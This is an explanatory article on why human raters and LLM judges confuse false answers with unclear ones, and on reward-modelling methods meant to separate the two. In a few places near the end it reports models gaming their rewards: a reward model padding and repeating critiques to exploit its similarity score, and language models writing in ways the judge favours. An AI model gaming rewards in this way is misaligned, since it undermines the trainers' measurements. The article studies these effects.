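The researchers had GPT-4 write twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions and edited the results by hand. Some versions contained factual errors, such as an answer about stress that recommended ten cups of coffee a day. Others were accurate but imitated the spelling or grammar of someone learning English. Judges compared two versions at a time on accuracy, helpfulness and language, which included clarity, grammar and tone.

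Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. These work like Bradley-Terry scores on a larger scale: a lead of 100 points means that the higher-rated version should win about 64% of the time, counting ties as half a win. The ratings for answers of about 50 words were:

| Short answer | Crowd: accuracy | Crowd: language | Experts: accuracy | Experts: language | GPT-4: accuracy | GPT-4: language |
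|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 963 | 1007 | 1040 | 1068 | 1158 | 1199 |
| About three major factual errors | 955 | 982 | 787 | 879 | 746 | 871 |
| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 956 | 930 | 898 | 884 | 908 | 465 |

When asked specifically about accuracy, the crowdworkers rated all three kinds of answer almost the same. The correct answer led the one with three major errors by eight points, which means it would beat it only about 51% of the time.

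The experts, who had master's degrees from English-speaking countries, did notice the errors. Their ratings imply that the correct answer would beat the false one on accuracy about 81% of the time. But they also rated true answers as much less accurate when the grammar was bad, which implies a 69% win rate for the well-written version. And they rated the language of the false answers about as low as that of the ungrammatical ones, so a low language rating from them didn't indicate whether an answer was badly written or wrong.

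Some of this overlap may be reasonable. Bad grammar can make a true claim false. The same answer about stress also praised "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga, which a rater might reasonably call incoherent. The experts judged only 200 sampled comparisons, so their ratings are imprecise.

GPT-4 separated the two faults best when rating language, where it put false answers about 400 points above ungrammatical ones. It had an advantage over the human raters because it judged each aspect in a separate query, while they judged all three together. Even so, bad grammar lowered its accuracy ratings by 250 points.

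### Length, reading ease and emojis

Readability, like confidence and grammar, can affect a rating of something else. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, cite psychological research showing that easy-to-read text makes a better impression, whatever its substance. If this extends to judgments of truth, raters will wrongly mark some unclear answers as false and miss some false answers that read smoothly. But the cited research concerns impressions of quality, and doesn't by itself show that readable statements also seem truer.

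Their own analysis is about length and uses PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models and then described their favourite answer to each opening prompt on seven aspects. Raters tended to find a favourite answer more "factual and informative" when it was longer than its rivals. The association was small, with perceived factuality rising by 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of length. The number of figures and names per hundred words, which might seem a better sign of factual content, had almost no association with perceived factuality (0.01).

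The question's wording makes this hard to interpret. Longer answers are often more informative, and people had no way to say that an answer was informative but false.

Chen and colleagues also found evidence that people distinguish between aspects to some extent. Models that raters scored highly on one aspect tended to score highly on the others, as one would expect if a general impression influences every rating. But people who said they cared about a particular aspect gave relatively high ratings to models that *other* people considered strong on it, even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the models' general quality. The relationship disappeared when they paired each priority with a different aspect. Ratings of separate aspects therefore contain some information specific to each aspect, at least when averaged over many people.

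Asking about a single, narrowly defined quality doesn't remove these influences either. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026), eight language models summarised sentences in one to five emojis, and three Bangla speakers rated how well the emojis captured the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences. The average number of emojis a model used accounted for 78.7% of the differences between the models' average ratings. The gap between the best and worst models was about what two extra emojis would produce.

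Sadab and Sakhawat trained a simple classifier to recover each sentence's emotion from the emojis alone, and its success had no clear relation to the human ratings. When they compared only summaries with the same number of emojis, one model moved from sixth place to first. More emojis might express an emotion better, but the classifier result gives little sign that this explains the ratings.

The 78.7% figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because differences between models made up just 0.7% of the variation in ratings. Of the three raters, one strongly preferred more emojis, another weakly preferred them, and the third's preference was not clearly different from zero.

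### Correctness and coherence in HelpSteer

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets show how ratings of accuracy and clarity behave on a larger scale. In *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 trained annotators scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness and four other aspects, including correctness (all the relevant facts, without errors) and coherence (consistency and clarity of expression). *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used stronger models and at least three annotators per answer.

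| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of correctness with helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Correlation of coherence with helpfulness | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Average coherence, out of 4 | 3.30 | 3.64 |
| Standard deviation of coherence | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Standard deviation of helpfulness | 0.98 | 1.27 |

Raters may care mostly about correctness, but the lower correlation for coherence doesn't show that they care less about clarity than they used to. Wang and colleagues say the correlation is probably lower because most answers in HelpSteer2 were coherent, and a quality that hardly varies can't explain much of the variation in anything else.

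A short calculation supports them. Multiplying the correlation between coherence and helpfulness by the standard deviation of helpfulness, then dividing by that of coherence, gives the average change in helpfulness per point of coherence. This was 0.81 points in HelpSteer and 0.97 in HelpSteer2. Incoherence therefore went with at least as large a drop in helpfulness in the newer data, but there were fewer incoherent answers.

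The first half, that raters care mostly about correctness, has better support. In HelpSteer, the four aspects together account for 73.0% of the variation in helpfulness, and correctness alone accounts for 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness), so the coherence score adds almost nothing once the correctness score is known.

For this to be true while coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness, correctness and coherence must have a correlation of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 with each other. One possible explanation is that weak models produce answers that are both muddled and wrong, and the annotators rated them accurately. Another is that annotators who found an answer confusing lowered its correctness score as well. Some of what looks like a concern for correctness would then be a dislike of unclear writing.

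The definition of correctness adds to the problem because it requires all the relevant facts. A true but incomplete answer loses points, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the answer said anything false.

The HelpSteer2 figures are some evidence that the correctness and helpfulness scores influenced each other. Agreement between two annotators scoring the same answer was 0.79 for each quality, where 1 is perfect agreement. If different people had scored the two qualities, that much disagreement would have limited the correlation between them to about 0.92, even after averaging three people's scores for each. The actual correlation is 0.94, which suggests that each annotator's personal reaction affected both scores. The difference is small, and the calculation treats the agreement figure as a measure of reliability, so I wouldn't rely much on this comparison alone.

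Annotators agreed much less about coherence (0.43), partly because the scores varied so little. People may also differ in what they find clear.

### Telling a halo from a real correlation

The halo effect is the influence of an overall impression on ratings of separate aspects, and psychologists have studied it since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920. A strong correlation between two ratings doesn't prove a halo effect. Students who argue well also tend to have good grammar, so even a perfect marker would give correlated scores for argument and grammar.

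Researchers can tell a false answer from an unclear one by looking at how a rater's scores differ from the expected scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied this method to essay marking. A statistical model predicts each score from the essay's quality, the rater's severity and the aspect's difficulty. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction.

Suppose the model predicts that a rater will give an essay 3 for grammar and 2 for argument, but the rater gives 4 and 3. Both residuals (actual score minus predicted score) are +1. If the rater gives another essay one point less than predicted on both, both residuals are −1. When the residuals keep rising and falling together like this, something other than the essay's general quality is affecting both scores, probably a halo. If the residuals are unrelated, there is no sign of a halo, even if the raw scores agree closely.

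The result depends on what is expected under the model. Sunkavalli found that the same human raters' residual correlations ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when he modelled the raters alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when he modelled them together with AI judges. Halo figures from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same model and scoring scheme. The method also requires several raters per answer, so it can't be applied to the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer.

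### Are LLM judges any better?

Developers increasingly use LLM judges, language models prompted to rate answers, in place of people. Early tests suggested that these judges have a much larger halo than people do. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for coherence and for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the article. If a summary read well, GPT-4 almost always rated it as faithful too. The correlation between its two scores was 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts.

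GPT-4 had written all its scores in a single output, so each score could depend on the ones before it. Stureborg and colleagues tested this by changing the order in which GPT-3.5 scored the aspects. Its coherence scores correlated at 0.40 with the experts' when it scored coherence first, and at about 0.36 when it scored coherence third or fourth.

The comparison with humans probably exaggerates the difference, because the experts rated most summaries as highly consistent. Scores that barely vary tend to correlate weakly with any other measure, as with coherence in HelpSteer2.

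Other evidence from the same period suggests that LLM judges mixed up aspects. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of edit, each meant to damage one aspect of a text, such as putting a sentence into the passive voice or changing "tablet" to "smartphone". A judge that keeps aspects apart should lower only the relevant scores, but even GPT-4 sometimes confused the aspects. Hu and colleagues also note that human raters conflate aspects when the definitions are vague, so some of the confusion comes from the questions.

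The comparison with people looks much less one-sided in Sunkavalli's preregistered audit, in which twelve newer models, including versions of Claude, Llama and Qwen, marked 2,377 student essays. In the planned comparison, the models' residual correlation averaged 0.26, against 0.15 for trained human markers. But the models marked Brazilian essays and the humans marked English ones, using different criteria.

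When Sunkavalli had the models mark the same English essays on the same criteria as the humans, the result reversed. On one set of essays, the median model had a residual correlation of 0.19, while the two human markers had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other set, the median model had 0.37 and the humans had 0.53 and 0.59. He ran this second comparison only after seeing the first and considers the question unresolved. His figures also average over every pair of criteria, so they don't isolate accuracy and clarity.

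He found that asking for each score in a separate query was a partial remedy, cutting the median residual correlation of six cheaper models from 0.31 to 0.16. Human raters could likewise judge accuracy in one session and clarity in another, though this would cost more.

LLM judges can still disagree with people when asked about each criterion separately. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash judge HelpSteer2 answers one criterion at a time. The models matched the human score 39% to 55% of the time. A rule that always predicted the same score was right 60% of the time, because some of the human scores vary little.

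These models and a fourth, classifier-like judge agreed with one another much more than with the human annotators (0.66 versus 0.31). Rao and Callison-Burch say that noisy human labels or the judges' shared tendency to be stricter than people could explain this. Either way, agreement between several LLM judges that an answer is unclear is weaker evidence than it looks, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

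An LLM judge's scores on separate aspects of an answer may not explain its overall verdict. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that these scores accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, about the same as for the people in HelpSteer, but only 10% in DeepSeek-R1-32B's. For a judge like DeepSeek-R1-32B, low marks for clarity are a poor guide to why it rejected an answer.

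Forcing a judge to choose a single cause can also make its labels depend on the order in which it tests for each cause. In the system described in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), an LLM judge applied a series of tests in order and gave each reasoning failure one label, though 50.1% of the failures fit several categories. Swapping two of the tests changed the most common label for eleven of the twelve models, and the share of failures in one category varied by about fifty percentage points depending on the order. A judge that had to label each disliked answer as either false or unclear would have the same problem with every answer that was both.

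## Does it help to have raters mark each kind of fault separately?

Marking each kind of fault separately helps to train better models, but there is much less evidence that it lets a reward model distinguish false answers from unclear ones. Raters can highlight each false sentence or unclear clause instead of giving the whole answer one label. Developers can then train a different reward model on each kind of mark.

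*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Fine-Grained RLHF, the best-known system of this kind.

### Marked passages and three reward models

Workers read a question, some Wikipedia passages and an answer from T5-large, a tiny language model by current standards. They highlighted anything in the answer that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and any fact that was wrong or that the passages didn't support. They also noted when the answer left out information in the passages.

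These workers had an easier job than the crowdworkers who missed most of the errors in confident answers, because they could check facts against the passages and refer to a human-written answer. Wu and colleagues had also chosen the 15 workers after reviewing about 70 attempts at a qualifying task.

Two workers rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a clause (text between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. They agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual error and 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete. Wu and colleagues therefore trained separate reward models to score each clause, the facts in each sentence, and the completeness of the whole answer. The first two give +1 for no error and −1 for an error. They trained the third on pairs of answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, so its scores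 have no fixed range.

The language model then receives a reward for each token:

$$r_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here *r_t* is the reward at position *t*, and *k* indexes the *K* = 3 reward models. Model *k* divides the answer *y* to prompt *x* into *L_k* segments and gives segment *j* the score *R_k(x, y, j)*. The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when *t* is *T_j^k*, the position of the segment's last token, and 0 otherwise, so each score is applied only at the end of its segment. The weight *w_k* sets how much model *k* counts. Wu and colleagues used 0.3 for relevance and coherence, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

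The last term is the usual drift penalty, with strength β. P_θ and P_init are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model give to the token *a_t* after the preceding text *s_t*.

### Scoring the boiling-water replies

The formula gives these scores to the three replies about boiling water, if the reward models judge every segment correctly and we leave out completeness and the drift penalty:

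| Reply | Relevance and coherence | Facts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False ("No. Water boils at 212 °F wherever you are.") | +0.6 | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| True but tangled | −0.9 | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| True but condescending | +0.6 | 0 | +0.6 |

The false reply has two sentences, both relevant but wrong. The tangled reply is a single true sentence, but its two commas split it into three incoherent clauses. The two replies have the same total score but are easy to distinguish by their separate scores.

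The tie occurs only because the tangled reply has commas. Without them, the reply would lose 0.3 for incoherence instead of 0.9, and its total would be +0.2.

The training algorithm gets more information than the total, because each reward is attached to a particular place in the text. But at the end of each false sentence, it receives only the sum of +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the error, which is −0.2.

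The scheme has no category for tone, so a reply containing a condescending sentence like "Most people pick this up at school" could lose points for other faults instead. A worker might mark the sentence as irrelevant, and the fact model might classify it as unsupported, since passages about boiling points don't cover what people learn at school.

### How accurate the reward models were

The relevance model classified 69.6% of clauses correctly, and the fact model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time. A fourth model, trained on the same workers' overall preferences, picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time.

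These percentages come from different tasks. In the fact model's training data, 68% of sentences had no factual error, so on similar data a model that never reported an error would score about 68%. The same approach would score only about 52% on relevance. Compared with these baselines, the relevance model learned more than the fact model, despite its lower accuracy.

The fairest comparison is between completeness and overall preference, because both models choose between two answers and would score 50% by guessing. The preference model did worse even though it had more than twice as many training pairs (14,981 against 6,821). Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall judgments are more ambiguous and subjective. That is plausible, but a program built the completeness pairs by comparing answers with the workers' corrected versions, and its fixed rule is probably easier to learn than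 people's preferences.

### What the language models learned

Training on overall preferences greatly reduced factual errors but made the answers more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Training on the separate rewards reduced factual errors further without this side effect, though it did little to improve relevance and coherence.

When workers compared the two systems' answers overall, they preferred the fine-grained system on 61 of 200 questions (30.5%) and the preference-trained one on 49 (24.5%), with ties on the rest. If the systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large almost three times in ten. The advantage in overall quality is therefore uncertain, but fine-grained annotation took about as long as preference annotation, roughly six minutes per question.

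Wu and colleagues also removed each reward model in turn. The scores below come from the reward models themselves:

| Reward models used in training | Clauses without relevance or coherence errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 |
| All except facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 |
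| All except relevance and coherence | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 |

Training without the fact model made the answers less accurate than they were at the start. The language model tended to answer directly without drawing on the passages, and it made a lot up. When trained without the relevance model, it copied long stretches of the passages.

This is good evidence that the relevance model can't replace the fact model, but it doesn't show that wording has no effect on the fact model's score. Researchers could test that by scoring a clear version and a tangled version of the same true sentence. There is some reason to think the scores might differ. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 of the fact model's mistakes and found that it often went wrong on sentences that paraphrased a passage heavily instead of copying from it, and the tangled reply about boiling water is a very heavy paraphrase.

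### Categories kept apart by rule

The experiment has two further limits as a test of whether a reward model can separate wrongness from unclarity.

Workers assigned highlighted text to one of five categories. Wu and colleagues merged these into two, according to whether a worker needed the passages to spot the fault. This grouped incoherence with irrelevance and repetition. Only about 1% of the marked errors were incoherence, so the relevance model had almost no examples of unclear writing to learn from.

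The workers also didn't check facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, which made up 76% of the highlighted passages. A clause that was both incoherent and false was therefore marked only as incoherent. When training the fact model, Wu and colleagues skipped sentences that had only this kind of mark, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat unchecked text as true.

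The rule saves time and avoids penalising the same words twice. But it also prevents the two labels from ever overlapping in the data, however often the faults overlap in the answers, so the lack of overlap isn't evidence that workers could tell the faults apart.

The form that CH-Wang and colleagues used is better suited to the question. It let annotators tick several reasons for one passage, with separate boxes for factually wrong statements, confusing writing, and a tone or style they didn't expect. Completing the form for a pair of answers took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than choosing the better answer.

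However, annotators agreed only moderately on which answer was better, and hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so a missing tick doesn't mean an annotator would have rejected the complaint. For the same reason, an empty "factually wrong" box is weak evidence that a passage was true.

CH-Wang and colleagues gave the reasons annotators had ticked to the language model that had written the answers, rather than training reward models on them, and asked it to repair one disliked passage at a time. Each version and the repaired version that followed it formed a preference pair. In human comparisons, a model trained on these pairs reached an Elo rating of 1634, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary preferences, which implies that it would win about 73% of the time. The margin of error was wide, and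 the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ticked reasons rather than the highlighting and rewriting. They also ask whether annotators could skip the reasons and let the model guess what was wrong.

### When separate labels don't help

More detailed labels can also produce a worse reward model. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to predict how satisfied people were with about 5,000 AI-generated images. One model learned directly from the overall ratings. Others first predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the objects in the prompt, then combined them into a score. The direct model predicted new ratings better and needed fewer labels.

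AI models supplied the attributes, so this didn't test human fault labels. The difference also nearly disappeared when people compared images that the two approaches scored highly. They preferred the direct model's choice 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure the rest of the time.

In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues invented a target score that depended on exactly three attributes. A reward model trained on those three did better than one trained on the score alone. Adding irrelevant attributes made little difference, while using only irrelevant ones made the predictions much worse. So separate labels can help, but only if they cover what people care about. A form with boxes for error and unclarity but none for tone would not capture a rater's objection to rudeness.

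Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that a more accurate reward model for each fault doesn't guarantee a better language model either. They used Wu and colleagues' question-answering data to train reward models whose accuracy ranged from 64% to 77% for facts, 49% to 69% for relevance and 44% to 70% for completeness. Language models did best when trained with moderately accurate reward models rather than the most accurate ones.

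The judges in this experiment were reward models, with the same accuracies that Wu and colleagues reported for theirs (69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%). Some T5-small models, which are much smaller than T5-large, scored above 0.9 for factuality, whereas Wu and colleagues' full system scored about 0.82. These scores don't establish that the small models were that accurate, because the judge misclassifies more than a fifth of sentences and the models may have learned to write in a way that the judge scores highly. The judges' errors could therefore explain part of the paradox, and human checks of the answers would help to settle this.

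### Newer reward models

One problem with separate labels is that developers have far less data on why people preferred an answer than on which answer they preferred. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, addressed this by training one network on both kinds of data. It has two output layers, one for overall preference and one for scores on aspects such as correctness and verbosity. Training minimises the usual Bradley-Terry loss plus the squared error of the aspect scores.

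Reward models did better when trained on both aspect ratings and overall preferences than on either alone. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer, a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on HelpSteer2's aspect ratings scored 66.0. Adding 40,000 overall preferences raised this to 79.9. In a smaller model, adding aspect ratings to the training data raised the overall-preference score from 64.2 to 71.0.

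For these tests, Zhang and colleagues averaged the aspect scores into one number, so the results don't show whether the correctness score responds only to correctness. Sharing a network might even make separation harder. If people's overall preferences include a liking for smooth prose, that liking could affect the correctness score through the shared part of the network.

In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained separate reward models for style, legal content (such as facts and statutes) and reasoning in Chinese legal writing. The style model chose correctly in 81.75% of its test cases. When they merged the three models by adding up the changes that training had made to each, accuracy on style fell to 69.75%, while accuracy on legal content fell by less than a point. Style accuracy fell even though the changes barely overlapped, which had suggested that merging would do little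 harm. Keeping the models separate therefore preserved a distinction that the merged model partly lost. However, the labels came from automatic rules and LLM judges, and "style" meant resemblance to real court documents, which isn't the same as clarity.

Other developers have gone back to a single aspect. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes an LLM judge that originally scored answers on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. The scores were strongly correlated, so the developers kept only helpfulness. Truthfulness had done slightly better on average across three benchmarks, but they rejected it because it was the least correlated with the other aspects and so represented them least well. That makes sense if the goal is to approximate the average of the four scores, but not if it is to find out why an answer is bad, because the least correlated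 score adds the most information.

A more direct approach is to ask people which aspects decided their choice. In *VA-Judger* (2026), which concerns generated video with sound, people picked the better of two clips and named the qualities that justified their choice. The reward model earned full credit in training only if it picked the same clip and its scores on those qualities also favored that clip. This comes closer than separate ratings to recording why people chose a clip, but the labels depend on how well people know their own reasons.

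Preferences can also be split up without fault labels. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) does this by finding the directions in which preference data vary most and turning each into a separate score. But one direction won't necessarily correspond to error and another to unclarity. If the two faults usually occur together, they will probably share a direction.

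### Why the weights bring back a single number

Separate scores are enough for a developer who only wants to know which faults a model's answers have. But training a language model usually requires adding the scores together, and the sum doesn't show which fault lowered it.

Choosing the weights means deciding how many muddled clauses are as bad as one false sentence. Fault labels can't settle this, because they record which faults an answer has, not how much each one matters. Developers can set the weights by hand or, as *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes, learn them from overall preferences, but learning them brings back the problems of inattentive raters and correlated faults. The right weights may also change from question to question, since a small error matters more in a drug dose than in a joke.

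Changing the weight on one fault can affect another. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance and coherence from 0.2 to 0.4 and kept the other weights the same, the share of sentences without factual errors fell from 86% to 76%. The answers became shorter and drew less on the passages.

Equal weights can favor some qualities over others. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) points out that several minor style criteria can together outweigh a single criterion for factual correctness. The balance also depends on how widely a judge spreads its scores. Suppose it gives 0.9 to clear answers and 0.1 to unclear ones, but 0.6 to true answers and 0.4 to false ones. It ranks answers correctly on both qualities, but with equal weights the 0.8 gap for clarity counts four times as much as the 0.2 gap for truth.

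A weighted sum also lets one quality make up for another, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. A model can miss a critical requirement and regain the lost reward by meeting easier ones.

A model that balances accuracy and clarity well can still lose under every fixed weighting of the two scores. For example, three versions of a model might score 90 for accuracy and 50 for clarity, 50 and 90, and 68 and 68. The balanced version beats the first only if accuracy has less than 45% of the weight, and the second only if accuracy has more than 55%. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) addresses this limitation by changing the weights during training.

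How much the weighting of criteria matters depends on whether the scores are used for evaluation or training. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and a judge's verdicts fixed and varied only how they were combined. No weighting method brought consistent improvements, and the design of the criteria seemed to matter more. But the experiment was about evaluation. A language model in training changes its answers to raise the total score, so it can exploit bad weights that would do little harm in an evaluation.

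A model can also exploit badly designed scores. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that the rewards in several published methods favoured length, formatting or brevity over factuality. In one method, the factuality term outweighed the relevance term, and the reward rose with the number of filler claims.

### Putting facts first

The training algorithm can lose more information after the scores are added. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares several answers to the same prompt and rescales their total rewards. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers, each of which can earn one point for each of two qualities, say accuracy and clarity. If one answer earns both points and the other earns none, their rescaled rewards are 0.71 and −0.71. If the better answer earns only one point and the other still earns none, the rescaled rewards are again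 0.71 and −0.71.

GDPO rescales the score for each quality before adding them, so an answer that scores higher on both gets a total of 1.41. This restores some of the lost detail, but it doesn't help in the case that matters most here, where one answer is true but unclear and the other is false but clear. Each answer leads by the same amount on one quality, so with equal weights their totals are equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

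Giving accuracy a larger weight breaks the tie, but Liu and colleagues found that larger weights often fail when one quality is much easier to achieve, because the model still optimizes for the easier one. In their experiments on maths problems, where answers had to be both correct and brief, rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies a stricter rule, under which failing a single essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero.

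If Wu and colleagues' relevance and coherence scores counted only when a sentence was factually correct, clear prose could no longer make up for an error. The false reply about boiling water would lose its +0.6 and drop to −1.0, while the tangled one would stay at −0.4.

But this makes the fact model's mistakes more harmful. If it wrongly scored the tangled reply as false, the reply would get −0.5 for facts, and the −0.9 for incoherence, which correctly identified the fault, would have no effect on training. The language model would then learn to avoid a true statement.

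## Do written reasons show why an answer was rejected?

A written reason, or rationale, usually identifies a flaw in an answer, but that flaw may not be why the rater rejected it. People sometimes give reasons for choices they never made. Many rationales in training data were written by language models that were given the rater's choice but no other information about the rater.

### Rationales from a language model

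Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, added reasons to DPO, which trains a language model directly on preference pairs. For each pair, they told a language model which answer had won and had it explain why. They then trained on the pair and the explanation together by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)]\big) - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(e \mid x, y_w \succ y_l)$$

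As in KTO, *r*_θ is the log of how much more probable an answer is under the model in training, π_θ, than under a fixed reference model. The part before γ is the ordinary DPO loss, with β scaling the gap between the two answers. It falls as training makes the winner *y_w* more probable and the loser *y_l* less probable, compared with the reference model. The part after it falls as the model becomes more likely to write the explanation *e* when told that *y_w* won. The weight γ, which was 2 in the main experiments, sets how much the explanations count.

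Models learned from fewer pairs when training included rationales. On one dataset, ordinary DPO needed about 9,000 pairs to beat the starting model 60% of the time, while DPO with rationales needed about 3,000. On both datasets, the model trained with rationales beat the one trained without them in more than 60% of direct comparisons once it had enough data.

Some of this advantage may come from brevity. On the same dataset, the model with rationales wrote answers less than a fifth as long as the DPO model's, and the judge, GPT-4o, had instructions to pick the more "helpful, harmless, and concise" answer. Win rates also rose on a benchmark that corrects for length, so brevity probably isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy on trivia questions improved only slightly, from 34.9% to 35.7% on one dataset and from 31.5% to 33.1% on the other.

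The content of the rationales mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales between pairs, the resulting model won fewer than 1% of comparisons with a model trained on the originals. When they reversed the rationales' meaning instead, the resulting model won 10%.

Neither test shows that the original rationales were the raters' own reasons. A shuffled rationale concerns a different question, and a reversed one contradicts the label. The experiments didn't cover the harder case of a rationale that fits both the answers and the label but names the wrong cause, such as "hard to follow" for a reply the rater rejected as false.

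The model that wrote the rationales received only the prompt, the two answers and the label. It could use general knowledge of what people tend to dislike, but it had no other information about why a particular rater chose one answer.

In one published example, a model gave two rationales for the same preference, one general and one detailed. They conflict over which answer was more detailed, yet both support the label. The question was about organs that help keep the body in balance. According to the general rationale, the winner simply named the kidneys, while the loser went into excessive detail. According to the detailed rationale, the winner explained which hormones the kidneys release, while the loser left this out.

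The theory from Just and colleagues has the same gap. They measure how informative a rationale is by how much it reduces uncertainty about which answer won. If raters choose one answer 75% of the time, that uncertainty is 0.81 bits, and a rationale that always supports the winner removes all of it. But a model that is given the winner can always write a rationale supporting it. That rationale is as informative as possible by this measure, even if it names the wrong fault in the rejected answer.

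### Rewarding the right verdict for the right reason

Critiques written by the people who judged the answers should be better evidence. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to train generative reward models, which are language models that write a critique of two answers before naming the better one.

Developers usually reward such a model only for naming the right winner. With just two options, it can easily be right for a bad reason. In one example, a model compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and picked the first for its better structure. The human judge also picked the first, but because the second contained historical errors. Ordinary training would still fully reward the model because it picked the same answer as the judge.

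Models often seem to pick the right winner but give a flawed critique. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right winner, its critique was flawed 26% of the time. The figure was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller model trained specifically as a judge. A critique counted as flawed if it didn't match the human one closely enough, so the figures may include some sound critiques that raised different points.

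Wang and colleagues therefore give the model a bonus for matching the human's reasons:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the model names the wrong winner} \\ 1 & \text{if it names the right winner but } S \le 0.5 \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if it names the right winner and } S > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the size of the bonus, and *S* measures how similar the two critiques are. To calculate *S*, GPT-5-mini lists the key arguments in each critique and counts the matches. Precision is the share of the model's arguments that match the human's, and recall is the share of the human's arguments that appear in the model's critique. *S* is their F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

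Suppose a person rejects the reply "No. Water boils at 212 °F wherever you are" and the only reason they give is that it is false. A critique that mentions only the error scores 1. Adding one unrelated argument lowers precision to a half and *S* to 0.67, which is still enough for the bonus. With two unrelated arguments, *S* falls to exactly 0.5 and the critique no longer gets the bonus. A critique that criticizes only the wording scores 0.

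This gives the model a direct incentive to distinguish wrongness from unclarity. But GPT-5-mini is also instructed to count only the fatal error if the human critique identifies one. If someone calls a reply both false and badly written, the complaint about the writing doesn't affect the score. Fine-Grained RLHF had the opposite problem, since its workers didn't check facts in text they had already marked as incoherent.

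A language model judged critiques more accurately when it could compare them with human ones. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5-mini judged 24 correctly without the human critique and 42 with it. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that people's comments contain information that the judge missed in the answers.

#### Stretching a limited supply of critiques

Human critiques are expensive, and only 36,255 of the 164,062 preference pairs in the training data had one, all from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset. Wang and colleagues trained another model, MetaRM, on these pairs to predict the reward a critique would receive, then used it to supply the bonus for the remaining pairs. They kept updating MetaRM during training because its accuracy fell as the reward model's critiques changed.

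The reward model also learned to exploit the similarity score. When the researchers measured similarity by recall alone, the model listed as many complaints as it could, which made it more likely to cover the human's. When they used F1, it began repeating the same critique after long training, so they added an instruction to score repetitive critiques zero.

The finished 7-billion-parameter model did better on all seven benchmarks than a version trained in the same way without the bonus. On average, it chose the better answer 63.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the other version, which is a modest gain for so much added complexity. The paper gives the higher average as 64.8%, but that doesn't match the seven scores it lists.

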